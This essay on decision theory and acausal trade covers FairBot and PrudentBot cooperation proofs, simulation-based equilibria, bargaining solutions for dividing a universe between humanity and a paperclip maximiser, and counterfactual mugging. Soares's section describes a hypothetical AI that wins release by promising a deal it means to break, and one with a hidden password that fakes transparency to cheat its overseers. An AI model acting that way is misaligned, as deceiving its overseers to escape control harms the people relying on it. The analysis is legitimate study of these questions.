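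Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply the theorem to a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that they cooperate, which Vladimir Slepnev was the first to find, goes as follows:

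1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", so both FairBots cooperate.

The outcome depends on what each program does by default. If two programs cooperate by default but defect on finding a proof that the other defects, the same five steps prove that both defect.

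The proof doesn't refer to what either agent wants. FairBots also cooperate when they are written in different languages, and often when they use different axioms. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the axioms are sound. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also assumes soundness when it derives that two FairBots form an equilibrium, which means that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. By a bounded version of Löb's theorem, the result also holds for programs that check only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, which matters because no real program can search through infinitely many proofs.

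FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could defect against them at no risk. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and correct it in PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It needs an extra axiom for this, which states that the basic axioms are consistent. A FairBot defects against a constant defector because it can find no proof that the defector cooperates, and without the extra axiom PrudentBot couldn't rule out that such a proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators. (Whether taking from an unconditional cooperator is wrong is a separate question.)

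Neither program is much use to a person thinking about another universe. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opaque program such as a large neural network, and a human brain is at least as opaque. In these games, each program also receives the other's code. A causal theorist could submit a FairBot because her opponent will read it and respond. Agents in different universes don't receive each other's code, so each would have to work out the other's from scratch.

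### Simulating each other

Another approach is to run the other agent's program, see what it does and then do the same. This works if only one side tries it. If you simulate a maximiser that is simulating you, your simulation has to contain its simulation of you, which contains your simulation of it, and so on without end.

Oesterheld found a way to stop the regress. His program cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating further. Each program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, each player starts a chain of 19 nested simulations on average.

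If you always cooperate with Oesterheld's program, it always cooperates with you. Its drawback is that if you always defect, it still cooperates with probability ε, here 5%. The gap *p* − *q* is therefore 1 − ε, and cooperating is better for you if (1 − ε)*b* > *c*. This method doesn't require either agent to understand the other's code, but each must have the code and be able to run it.

Simulating opponents is harder with three players. Cooper and colleagues point out that if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is small, that is nearly two, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but a program that sees its opponent defect then can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing someone else. Their solution is to give all the programs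 the same random numbers, so that each can make its simulations stop sooner than it does. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that programs can reach by comparing code.

A maximiser might be able to simulate you when you can't simulate it. It could then make its help depend on what you do, but you couldn't check whether it had. It would know this, so it would have little reason to repay you.

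### The rock marked "cooperate"

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, has argued that people wrongly think theories of this kind make agents friendly to one another. The agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. In his variant of Newcomb's problem, an entity puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, and says only that it has already decided whether to fill the first. It has made no prediction, so an agent who follows functional decision theory takes both boxes. For the same reason, she defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock marked "cooperate". The rock "cooperates" whatever she does, so *p* and *q* are both 1.

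This verdict assumes that the rock is the only opponent she could have faced. Soares describes a world in which 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate with her only if she would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs from the first section, she gets 2 every time if she cooperates with everyone. If she defects against rocks, she gets 3 from each rock, but the other opponents then defect and she gets 1 from each of them, so she averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. She should therefore cooperate even when she can see that she is facing a rock. With these payoffs, defecting against rocks would be better only if they made up more than half of all opponents. Soares doubts that the real world is like this. A paperclip maximiser cares about how many paperclips its opponents can offer, and he sees no reason to expect that most of those paperclips would come from agents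 who punish the mistreatment of rocks.

If you resolve to make paperclips whatever the maximiser does, it has no reason to make anyone for you. Allowing for the chance that it won't reciprocate doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers people deciding whether to release an AI that wants paperclips, in return for half the universe. They can't really follow how it thinks, but they give it a 50% chance of keeping the deal and release it, since a quarter of the universe on average beats their alternatives. They would also have released an AI that meant to break the deal, because they couldn't tell the difference. The AI therefore goes free either way, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking the deal.

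Soares imagines a maximiser with a password hidden in its code. It cooperates with agents that understand the code well enough to find the password, and cheats everyone else. It can then trade with its equals and still cheat people who can see only that it seems cooperative. It has some reason to make itself easy to understand, since that would let people trade with it, but Soares thinks it has a stronger reason to fake being easy to understand.

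### The causal theorist's objection and the wager

A causal decision theorist can accept every probability in the toy model and still refuse to make paperclips, because the maximiser's choice depends on what happens in its own universe, which she can't affect. To her, giving up lives for evidence that the maximiser is generous is like giving up smoking for evidence that you don't have the lesion.

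MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is nearly sure of causal decision theory should usually still act as an evidential theorist would. In their version of Newcomb's problem, two boxes hold doses of a cure. The first holds one dose. The second holds ten if a predictor with a 99% record foresaw that you would take only the second box, and none otherwise. On the evidential view, taking only the second box saves 9.9 people on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On the causal view, taking both saves one more. If you give the evidential view a probability of 1%, its 8.8 lives count for 0.088 and the causal view's one life counts for 0.99, so the evidential stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as high to favor taking only the second box.

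People like you who face similar choices can raise the evidential stakes that far. If your taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same, each person adds 1% of the original stakes, and 1,025 people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a conservative number, since by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10 quadrillion future lives.

The argument assumes that you should hedge between decision theories. Our intuitions offer some support for this, since taking one box seems right when the second box adds only a stick of gum and the prediction concerns a million doses, but taking both seems right when the gum and the doses are swapped. However, anyone unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to hedge, then how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they have no solution to this regress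 and consider it an open question whether you should hedge at all.

The wager adds little to the case for a deal with a single maximiser. If you give the evidential view a probability *w*, and hedge by weighting each theory's expected value by its probability, helping is the better choice if *w*(*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*. In the paperclip example, *w* must be over 20% even if the maximiser is certain to match your choice. In Chi and Aldred's toy model, about 9% is enough. If that model has ten times as many agents, with the same proportions and correlations, a little under 1% is enough.

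Some correlations work against the evidential view. MacAskill and colleagues describe an evil twin who always chooses as you do but whose winnings, half the size of yours, go to a charity that undoes your charity's work. The twin halves the evidential stakes without changing the causal stakes. There may also be agents who tend to do the opposite of you. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance between these agents and those who match you would be a remarkable coincidence, so the evidential stakes would still be high, although the evidential view might then recommend the opposite act. In an infinite universe, infinitely many copies of you save infinitely many people whichever box you all take, so the number of people saved can't rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues instead compare expected value in larger and larger regions around you, but that method can conflict with the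 principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

### Whether you resemble a paperclip maximiser

The wager also assumes that the correlations exist. Someone can fully accept evidential reasoning and still doubt that her choice is correlated with a paperclip maximiser's. Even similar people don't reliably choose alike. Hofstadter's friends had plenty in common, but when they played his prisoner's dilemma, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

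Chi and Aldred expect reasoning to converge to some extent, though they admit that this is contested. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents will tend to find it, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. They also treat a link as a property of a particular decision, so you and a paperclip maximiser could differ in almost every respect, including in your goals, and still handle this one choice alike. The two AIs in *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* have different goals and identical decision procedures, but only because one programmer built both.

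Nobody designed you and the maximiser to decide in the same way. A person's decision may come from sympathy, habit or a fondness for the argument, and a maximiser may have nothing that corresponds to these. Chi and Aldred add that you can probably use only a small part of whatever influence you have, because you use it by thinking about such links, and many agents whose choices resemble yours never think about them. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively concludes that cooperating with distant misaligned AIs, as well as with evolved aliens, would not make us care much more about these interventions.

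Resemblance alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a gap of more than 0.2 between an ordinary person and an actual paperclip maximiser. A maximiser that models you accurately and helps only if you help could produce one, but you need some reason to think that this particular maximiser works that way. Two AIs with the same decision procedure, or two agents that can read each other's code, are much more likely to have a gap that large.

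### How a false belief in a link would show

Someone who thinks the gap is 0.5 when it is 0.1 expects to gain 150 lives by making paperclips, but loses 50 on average. She would never see the shortfall, because it would be in another universe, so she could only detect her mistake by checking her reasoning.

One sign is that all her evidence is about how helpful the maximiser is. Evidence that it comes from a generous line of agents, or that it has a good decision theory, may raise *q* as much as *p*.

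The correlation can also disappear once an agent takes account of what she already knows about herself. Suppose that agents from crowded planets help 70% of the time and agents from empty planets 30% of the time, and that neighbouring universes tend to have the same kind of planet. For an observer who doesn't know which kind of planet she comes from, her helping is evidence that the maximiser will help. But she knows that her planet is crowded. If she learns nothing more from her choice, the chance that the maximiser helps is the same whatever she does. Evidential theorists use a similar argument, the "tickle defence", to explain why they can smoke in the lesion problem. Once you have noticed your craving for a cigarette, you learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

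Her plans can also show that she isn't treating the two choices as linked. She may conclude that the maximiser will cooperate because it reasons as she does, and then decide to defect at the last moment. But if it does reason as she does, it has also decided to defect. Or she may find that she would still make the paperclips if she learned that the maximiser was a rock. Her help is then unconditional, and a maximiser that models her accurately will see that it can get the paperclips without helping her in return.

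An agent that can run the other's program can test for a link directly. It runs the program once against a version of itself that helps and once against a version that doesn't. If the program does the same thing both times, there is no link.

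## Working out the gains and a fair split

Two agents whose choices are linked still have to settle how much each will do for the other. In the example where 100 lives become 500, you and the maximiser exchange all your matter, but you would also both gain from exchanging half of it. Since you can't talk, you each have to work out the terms alone and arrive at the same ones.

### The Mad Scientist problem

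*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* describes a case simple enough to calculate. Alice, a computer scientist, has written two AIs that share a decision procedure. One is a friendly AI with human values, and the other is a paperclip maximiser. She will start only one, which will grow into a superintelligence, and she tosses a coin to choose between them. The coin lands heads, so she starts the friendly AI. Some years later it learns about the toss. Should it make paperclips because the maximiser would have helped humanity if the coin had landed tails?

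One reply proposes a deal in which the friendly AI turns 60% of the universe into paperclips and the maximiser would have given humanity 40% had the coin landed the other way, so humanity gets 40% in either case. Another reader imagines the friendly AI filling vaults with paperclips made from spare aluminium, and the maximiser preserving human cities among its mountains of paperclips. The proof search from the previous section could enforce the deal.

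Whether the friendly AI should still give to the other side once it knows the coin landed heads is a separate question. The terms are easier to judge as they stand before the toss, when neither side knows which of them will give.

Suppose a share *s* of the universe is worth √*s* to humanity, so the whole universe is worth 1 and a quarter of it is worth 0.5. The maximiser values every paperclip equally, so a share *s* is worth *s* to it.

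| | Humanity's share on heads | Humanity's share on tails | Expected value to humanity | Expected value to the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **The deal** | 40% | 40% | about 0.63 | 0.60 |

Both sides expect to gain, although the deal creates no extra matter.

### Where the gain comes from

The gain comes from humanity's diminishing returns, not from comparative advantage, because the universe suits both goals equally well on heads and on tails. On heads, humanity gives up the last 60% of the universe, which is worth 0.37 to it. On tails, it receives the first 40%, which is worth 0.63. The maximiser doesn't mind whether it gets its paperclips on heads or on tails, so it is happy to accept a guaranteed 60% of the universe in place of a 50% chance of all of it.

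One reader objected that risk aversion is a bug that humans would be better off without. The commenter who had proposed the deal replied with an example in which bread and a circus ticket cost a dollar each. Without the bread you would starve, so you prefer a certain dollar to a 60% chance of two dollars. You would also refuse to have your risk aversion removed, because you would then take gambles that might starve you.

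Some risk aversion is a mistake. Someone might prefer a certain €100 to a 99% chance of €105, and also prefer a 66% chance of €105 to a 67% chance of €100. The first choice makes sense only if €100 is worth more than 99% of what €105 is worth to them, and the second only if it is worth less than 98.5%. The deal with the maximiser doesn't depend on this kind of inconsistency.

This depends on how quickly humanity's returns diminish. If a share *s* were worth *s*^0.9, then 40% of the universe would be worth 0.44 to humanity, less than the coin toss, and humanity would need at least 46%. Someone who wants as many flourishing people as possible, and counts each equally, has no diminishing returns. She would lose by accepting less than half, and the maximiser would lose by offering more. The proposer expected most goals as complex as ours to have diminishing returns, because we meet the most important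 needs first. That seems right for people's own needs, but less obvious for what they want to happen in distant galaxies.

If both AIs exist, each in its own universe, then without a deal humanity has all of one universe and none of the other. With the deal, it has 40% of each, or 0.8 of a universe in total. If returns diminish separately in each universe, the two shares are worth √0.4 + √0.4 = 1.26, and humanity gains. If returns diminish with the total, humanity ends up with √0.8 = 0.89 instead of 1. So the deal that insures humanity against a coin toss benefits it in this case only if people value having some of each universe, or if each universe has a few places that are especially good for people.

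### When no deal exists

A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser cannot both gain from a deal if each cares only about the total number of paperclips. Any agreement that changes the total harms one of them, however much the physics of their universes differ.

Agents with opposed goals can sometimes still make a deal. Suppose Alice's coin decides between a maximiser with diminishing returns, for which filling a share *s* of the universe with paperclips is worth √*s*, and a minimiser that counts every paperclip equally. If both agree to fill 40% of the universe, the share the minimiser expects to be filled falls from 50% to 40%, and the maximiser's expected value rises from 0.50 to 0.63. Opponents can also make a deal if they share some other interest. Oesterheld quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should cancel out part of their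 spending and give the money to a cause they both support.

Even where a deal exists, it is hardly worth making if agents soon have to sacrifice much of their own goals to help each other. Treutlein observes that an agent that has been working only for its own goal can usually give another agent a little help while losing almost nothing, because its last few units of effort were achieving very little. How much further the trade can go depends on how quickly its losses grow as it helps more.

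### How sure each side has to be

The figures of 0.63 and 0.60 assume that both sides keep the deal. Suppose instead that the maximiser reciprocates with probability *p* if the friendly AI is willing to give, and never gives if the friendly AI isn't. Humanity's expected value is then

½ × 0.632 + ½ × *p* × 0.632,

which exceeds 0.5 only if *p* is greater than about 58%. The test from the previous section gives the same answer, as humanity pays 0.37 on heads for a chance of receiving 0.63 on tails.

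The maximiser has to be even more confident. It gives up 40% of the universe on tails for a chance of getting 60% of it on heads, so it gains from the deal only if the friendly AI is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate.

If neither is that confident, they can make a smaller deal, in which the friendly AI gives up 15% of the universe on heads and the maximiser gives up 5% on tails. Humanity then gains if the probability that the maximiser reciprocates is above about 35%, because a first 5% is worth a great deal to humanity. The maximiser needs a probability of 33% that the friendly AI reciprocates. If each side puts the probability at 50%, humanity's expected value is about 0.517 and the maximiser's is 0.5125. Both still gain, but much less than they would from the 60/40 deal with complete trust.

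### Choosing among the deals

If both sides keep their word, any fixed share for humanity between 25% and 50% is better for both than the coin toss. Humanity would prefer the coin toss to a share below 25%, and the maximiser would prefer it to giving humanity more than 50%. The reply proposing 40% assumed that both sides already know a single best deal, so it didn't address how to choose within this range.

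The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if there is no deal, and picks the outcome for which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. Here the disagreement point is 0.5 for each side, so we need the share *s* that maximises

(√*s* − 0.5) × (0.5 − *s*).

With *r* = √*s*, setting the derivative to zero gives 3*r*² − *r* − 0.5 = 0. The positive solution is *r* ≈ 0.608, so *s* = *r*² ≈ 0.37 and humanity gets about 37% of the universe. The expected values are about 0.61 for humanity and 0.63 for the maximiser.

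The disagreement point strongly affects the result. If Alice had used a coin with a 90% chance of heads, humanity would have expected 0.9 without a deal and the maximiser 0.1. The Nash solution would then have given humanity about 85%.

Four conditions together single out the Nash solution:

- No other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- The units in which we measure each side's value make no difference.
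- If the players swap positions, their payoffs swap too.
- Taking away options that the players wouldn't have picked anyway doesn't change what they pick.

Treutlein thinks the third condition may leave something out, since it can require equal treatment for players who contribute very different amounts. He still considers the Nash solution a plausible focal point, meaning an answer that agents who can't communicate might each choose because it stands out. It is simple, it follows from conditions that many agents might accept, and it emerges from a model in which players take turns making offers, with a small risk at each step that talks break down.

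The main alternative Treutlein considers is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. If the best outcome for each AI is to have the whole universe for its own goal however the coin lands, this rule gives humanity 38%. Treutlein objects to how the rule treats players with a common goal. When two players with the same goal bargain with a third over a surplus of 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and the Nash solution gives it two thirds. He thinks two thirds is right because two of the three players share that goal. But a rule that counts players in this way would favour a maximiser that could run many copies of itself, unless the bargain limited the weight given to copies.

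He also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, though he acknowledges that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain this. In any case, the count shows what economists on Earth find natural, and a paperclip maximiser may not share their intuitions.

### Comparing paperclips with people

Humanity's gain and the maximiser's have no common unit, so we can't judge whether a deal is fair by checking whether both sides gain the same amount. An agent's choices reveal which gambles it prefers, but it would make the same choices if we multiplied all its values by 100. We therefore can't use them to work out how much a paperclip matters compared with a person.

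In his model of acausal trade, Armstrong avoids the problem by taking the units as given and calling a deal fair when both agents benefit equally in those units. If the whole universe counts as 1 for each side, equal gains give humanity 38%. If we instead count a universe full of paperclips as 10 and leave the human scale alone, the maximiser needs only a tenth as many extra paperclips for the same gain, so humanity's share rises to 48%.

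Maximising the sum of the two values favours the side with the larger numbers, whereas equal gains favour the side with the smaller ones. When a universe of paperclips counts as 10, the total is highest if humanity gets 0.25% of the universe. The Nash solution stays at 37% in both cases, because multiplying one side's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same product is still the largest.

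Oesterheld nevertheless recommends that cooperating agents maximise a suitably weighted sum of all their values. He starts from the condition that if everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any compromise that meets this condition and handles gambles consistently must be a weighted sum of the individual values.

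The agents should also all use the same weights. Treutlein proves this for cases in which what one agent does for another doesn't depend on what the rest are doing. Suppose the friendly AI would keep 49% of the universe for humanity and the maximiser would give it 25%. Humanity would get 37% on average, with an expected value of 0.600. If both AIs gave humanity 37%, the maximiser would expect the same number of paperclips and humanity's value would rise to 0.608. For the same reason, Oesterheld argues against favouring one's own goal in the sum. If each agent can either gain some amount for itself or give the other slightly more, even a small bias will sometimes lead both to keep the smaller gain, leaving both with less.

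A familiar way to choose the weights is range normalisation, which sets each agent's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0, then counts all agents equally. In Alice's problem, this means maximising √*s* + (1 − *s*), which gives humanity a share of 25%. That share is worth 0.5 to humanity, so humanity gains nothing from the deal, while the maximiser's value rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

Oesterheld rejects range normalisation because it can leave some agents with no reason to join. In one of his examples, a millionaire's and a beggar's preferences count equally, so the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. In another, an agent cares mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable. Its everyday preferences cover only a small part of the scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that simply divides the world into good and bad states will usually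 outweigh it.

He thinks a better convention is to choose weights that give everyone equal expected gains from the compromise. This still requires comparing values between agents, but a bad comparison does less harm because everyone gains something, even if the split may be uneven. He suggests that agents who contribute more resources should perhaps receive more, and leaves the exact definition open.

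He also considers variance normalisation promising. It scales each agent's values so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. If we calculate the variance by treating every split of the universe as equally likely, humanity gets 37.5%. If we count only the two extremes, all people or all paperclips, it gets 25% and gains nothing. So the convention doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which outcomes we count.

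| Rule | Humanity's share | Value to humanity | Value to the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of values, range normalisation** | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 37% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| **Sum of values, variance normalisation over all splits** | 37.5% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| **Equal gains, whole universe worth 1 to each** | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **The deal proposed in the reply** | 40% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

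Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by normalising values, because any compromise should leave every participant better off. In his example, variance normalisation requires one player to give up 1 so that another, who can give nothing back, gains 3. The example is slightly unfair, because no deal could have benefited the first player, but it does show that the method can require a player to give something up and get nothing in return.

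Maximising a weighted sum can lead to the same outcome as a bargaining solution. Both AIs would reach the Nash solution if they maximised a sum in which human value counted about 1.22 times as much as paperclip value, and any weight between 1 and 1.41 would benefit both. Treutlein chooses the outcome first and then finds the weights that produce it, which seems the safer order. In this example, it would hardly matter if one AI settled on 37% and the other on 38%. They would lose far more if one of them used range normalisation, or doubted that the other would reciprocate.

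### How uncertainty shrinks the trade

Armstrong imagines agents in separate rooms who will never meet and may not all exist. Suppose you are one of two such agents, and helping gets steadily harder, so that you lose *x*²/2 units of value by giving the other agent *x* units. If you both certainly exist, each of you should give 1 unit. You each lose ½ and receive 1, for a net gain of ½.

Now suppose each of you thinks the other exists with probability *q*. Giving *x* is worth *qx* − *x*²/2 to you if the other agent, when it exists, gives the same amount. That is largest when *x* = *q*, so both of you give less than before. Your expected gain is then *q*²/2. When *q* is one half, you gain ⅛, a quarter of what you would gain if you were certain the other agent existed.

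Armstrong called this the "double decrease". A doubtful partner is less likely to help you, and gives less when it does, because it has the same doubts about you. The 15% and 5% deal between the two AIs is smaller for the same reason.

How quickly the gains disappear depends on what extra resources are worth. Treutlein models many players in separate universes, each with a type made up of its values and circumstances. Each player knows its own type but has only probabilities for the others. With many players, you benefit from a compromise if the help you expect from players with other goals is worth more than what you lose because players who share your goal compromise too. If you think nearly everyone shares your goal, you would expect to find few players to trade with.

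His examples have two goals with diminishing returns, and players tend to think their own goal is the more common one. His formulas give the following gains from the Nash solution, compared with everyone working only for their own goal. The logarithmic column is calculated for a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another player has the other goal | Gain if value is the square root of resources | Gain if value is the logarithm of resources |
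|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If utility is logarithmic in resources, the first few resources matter so much that getting any share is far more important than getting a large one. Eric Drexler called a situation like this a "Paretotopia". A paperclip maximiser, though, has no diminishing returns, so both columns are too optimistic for a trade with one.

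Treutlein also assumes that all the players start with the same probabilities and know that they do. But a person and a paperclip maximiser could easily disagree about how common paperclip maximisers are, and Treutlein is unsure how much of the analysis holds without this assumption.

### Whether a deal can be an equilibrium

A fair deal is useless if the agents have no reason to carry it out. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own action while the others' actions stay the same. When players can't affect one another, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to work for its own goals.

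Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that allows for evidential reasoning. Beliefs about everyone's acts form a dependency equilibrium if every act a player might take is at least as good for that player as the alternatives, given what each act indicates about the other players' acts. Cooperation between exact copies is one example.

The number of players can matter. In one of Treutlein's games, a player can produce 2 for each of two goals or 3 for its own goal alone, and each other player is equally likely to have either goal. With two players, cooperating produces at most 4 for a player's own goal, while defecting produces at least 4.5 on average, because the other player has the same goal half the time. Cooperating is better once there are at least four players. It would also be better with two if a player knew that the other had a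 different goal, for example because the other was a paperclip maximiser.

Treutlein proves that any arrangement which everyone likes at least as much as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, each player believes that if it departs from the arrangement, the others will have gone back to working for themselves. So the 60/40 deal is a dependency equilibrium, as is every other deal that gives humanity a fixed share from 25% to 50%. The theorem shows that agents with suitable beliefs could keep any of these deals, but not which one the maximiser has in mind or whether you have reason to hold those beliefs about it.

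### Threats and smaller groups

So far the disagreement point has been the outcome in which everyone works for their own goal, but a player might try to worsen what the other gets without a deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, both players get 3 if they don't bargain, but one can threaten an outcome that gives itself 2 and the other −3. If that threat becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the player who made it 4.75 and the other 2.5, which is less than the 3 the other would get without bargaining. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, and expects threats to matter even less when the agents never negotiate. A maximiser that threatens to fill its universe with suffering unless you make paperclips is therefore a poor model of a trading partner.

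With three or more agents, some may do better by leaving the rest out. Suppose each of three players can produce 3 for itself. Players 1 and 2 can each instead produce 2.5 for both themselves and the other, or 2 for all three players. Player 3 has little to offer them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they would leave the larger bargain, and player 3 would get only 3. A paperclip maximiser whose universe is poorly suited to supporting people could be in player 3's position.

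Leaving someone out can make them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 5 each and a third gets 15 when all pursue their own goals. If the first two instead pursue a goal they share, which is useless to the third, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No bargain can give the first two 8 each and the third 15, so any bargain that gives the third player at least 15 leaves at least one of the other two with less than 8. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome in which everyone works for themselves as the disagreement point when there are many agents. With only you and a maximiser, no smaller group can form, and neither of you has reason to reject a deal that is better for you both than working alone.

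### Setting the terms before or after learning more

A fair split also depends on how much the agents know when they choose it. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each press one of two buttons on a cake machine. One button sends a cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the reverse preference. The machine makes only one flavour, and they won't know which until the next day.

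Their positions today are symmetrical, so it seems fair to weigh their values equally. Each cake then goes to whoever prefers its flavour. If both flavours are equally likely, and a cake is worth 2 to an agent in its favourite flavour and 1 in the other, each agent expects 2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake.

They could instead wait to learn the flavour and then choose weights that benefit them both. Each would send 1.2 cakes to the other, and from today's point of view each would expect 1.8. Choosing the weights today is therefore better for both. But if they do that and the machine makes vanilla, the first agent has to send cake to the second and gets none in return.

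## Keeping a bargain after a coin toss has gone your way

The friendly AI in the Mad Scientist problem faces a choice like this once it learns that Alice's coin landed heads. Before the toss, a deal giving humanity 40% of the universe either way was worth about 0.63 to humanity, compared with 0.50 without a deal. Now humanity has the whole universe, worth 1, and keeping the deal would reduce that to about 0.63. The maximiser it bargained with never existed, so it can't give anything in return.

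### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, poses the problem in terms of money. Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. Omega comes to you, explains all this and tells you the coin landed tails. You had never heard of the game, you will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

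Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs you nothing. You lost your toss and the friendly AI won its toss, but you both face the choice of whether to give something up in the outcome that happened for the sake of a gain in the outcome that didn't.

The decision theories divide as they did over the coin toss between copies. Causal and evidential theorists who know that the coin landed tails refuse to pay. Updateless theorists pay, as do functional theorists on MacDermott and colleagues' definition. Evidential theorists refuse even though paying would be evidence that Omega rewards you on heads, because they already know that the coin didn't land heads. According to LessWrong, the verdict of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, is apparently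 undefined. Yudkowsky has argued that you should pay if Omega plays such games regularly, since paying improves your chances in the next round. A causal theorist can agree with that, but the argument doesn't apply to a maximiser that never existed, because there is no next round.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that you should bind yourself to pay if you get the chance before the toss. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. The dispute is about people who had no such chance.

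### The case for paying

Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega had told you that you would have won $10,000 if you were someone who pays on tails. You would then wish you were that sort of person. A commenter on Nesov's post argues that you should therefore want to be that sort of person while both outcomes are equally likely, and that being so means paying when the coin lands tails.

Scott Garrabrant thought counterfactual mugging feels like a trick, so he devised a card game with the same structure. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it. The other player, who can predict your habits almost perfectly, states the probability that your card is high, and you lose the square of that probability in dollars. If you draw a low card, showing it saves you 25 cents, because the other player says 0 instead of ½. But if you always show low cards, the other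 player knows that any card you hide is high, and you lose a dollar whenever you draw one. Always showing low cards therefore costs you 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs you 25. To follow the better policy, you have to give up 25 cents when you hold a low card, even though hiding low cards only benefits you when you draw a high one.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem under the name of binding, the ability to commit yourself irrevocably to a plan. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that the offers soon end. She can eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and leaving is worth −10. Whatever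 she does about the other pieces, taking the next one gets her more apple and makes no difference to whether she has to leave. She should therefore take it if she is sure that doing so won't influence her later choices. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

If Eve could bind herself to take the first million pieces and then stop, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists, conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself may be perfectly rational and still lose her place there. In their view, people do badly in such cases because they lack the ability to bind themselves, and their losses don't show that they reasoned badly.

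Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. The fact that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't. It would be an excuse if every theory did so, but some don't, including one that Meacham calls cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, you should find the complete strategy that looks best according to the beliefs you started with, and do what it prescribes for your present situation. You don't need to have planned in advance or to have unusual willpower. The strategy can prescribe different actions depending on what you learn, but what you learn doesn't change which strategy is best.

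An agent that follows this theory always acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it doesn't need to make commitments in advance. It pays Omega if its starting beliefs gave heads and tails equal chances. Meacham also sees it as a weakness of causal and evidential theory that each can recommend a strategy in advance and then recommend abandoning it, even though your values haven't changed and you have updated your beliefs correctly. Both do this in counterfactual mugging.

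For the causal theorist, even actually binding yourself to a deal doesn't always help. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its prediction before you are born, when nothing you do could influence it. Alice is better placed because she writes both AIs and can build the deal into their programs before the toss. Doing so causes whichever AI she starts to keep the deal.

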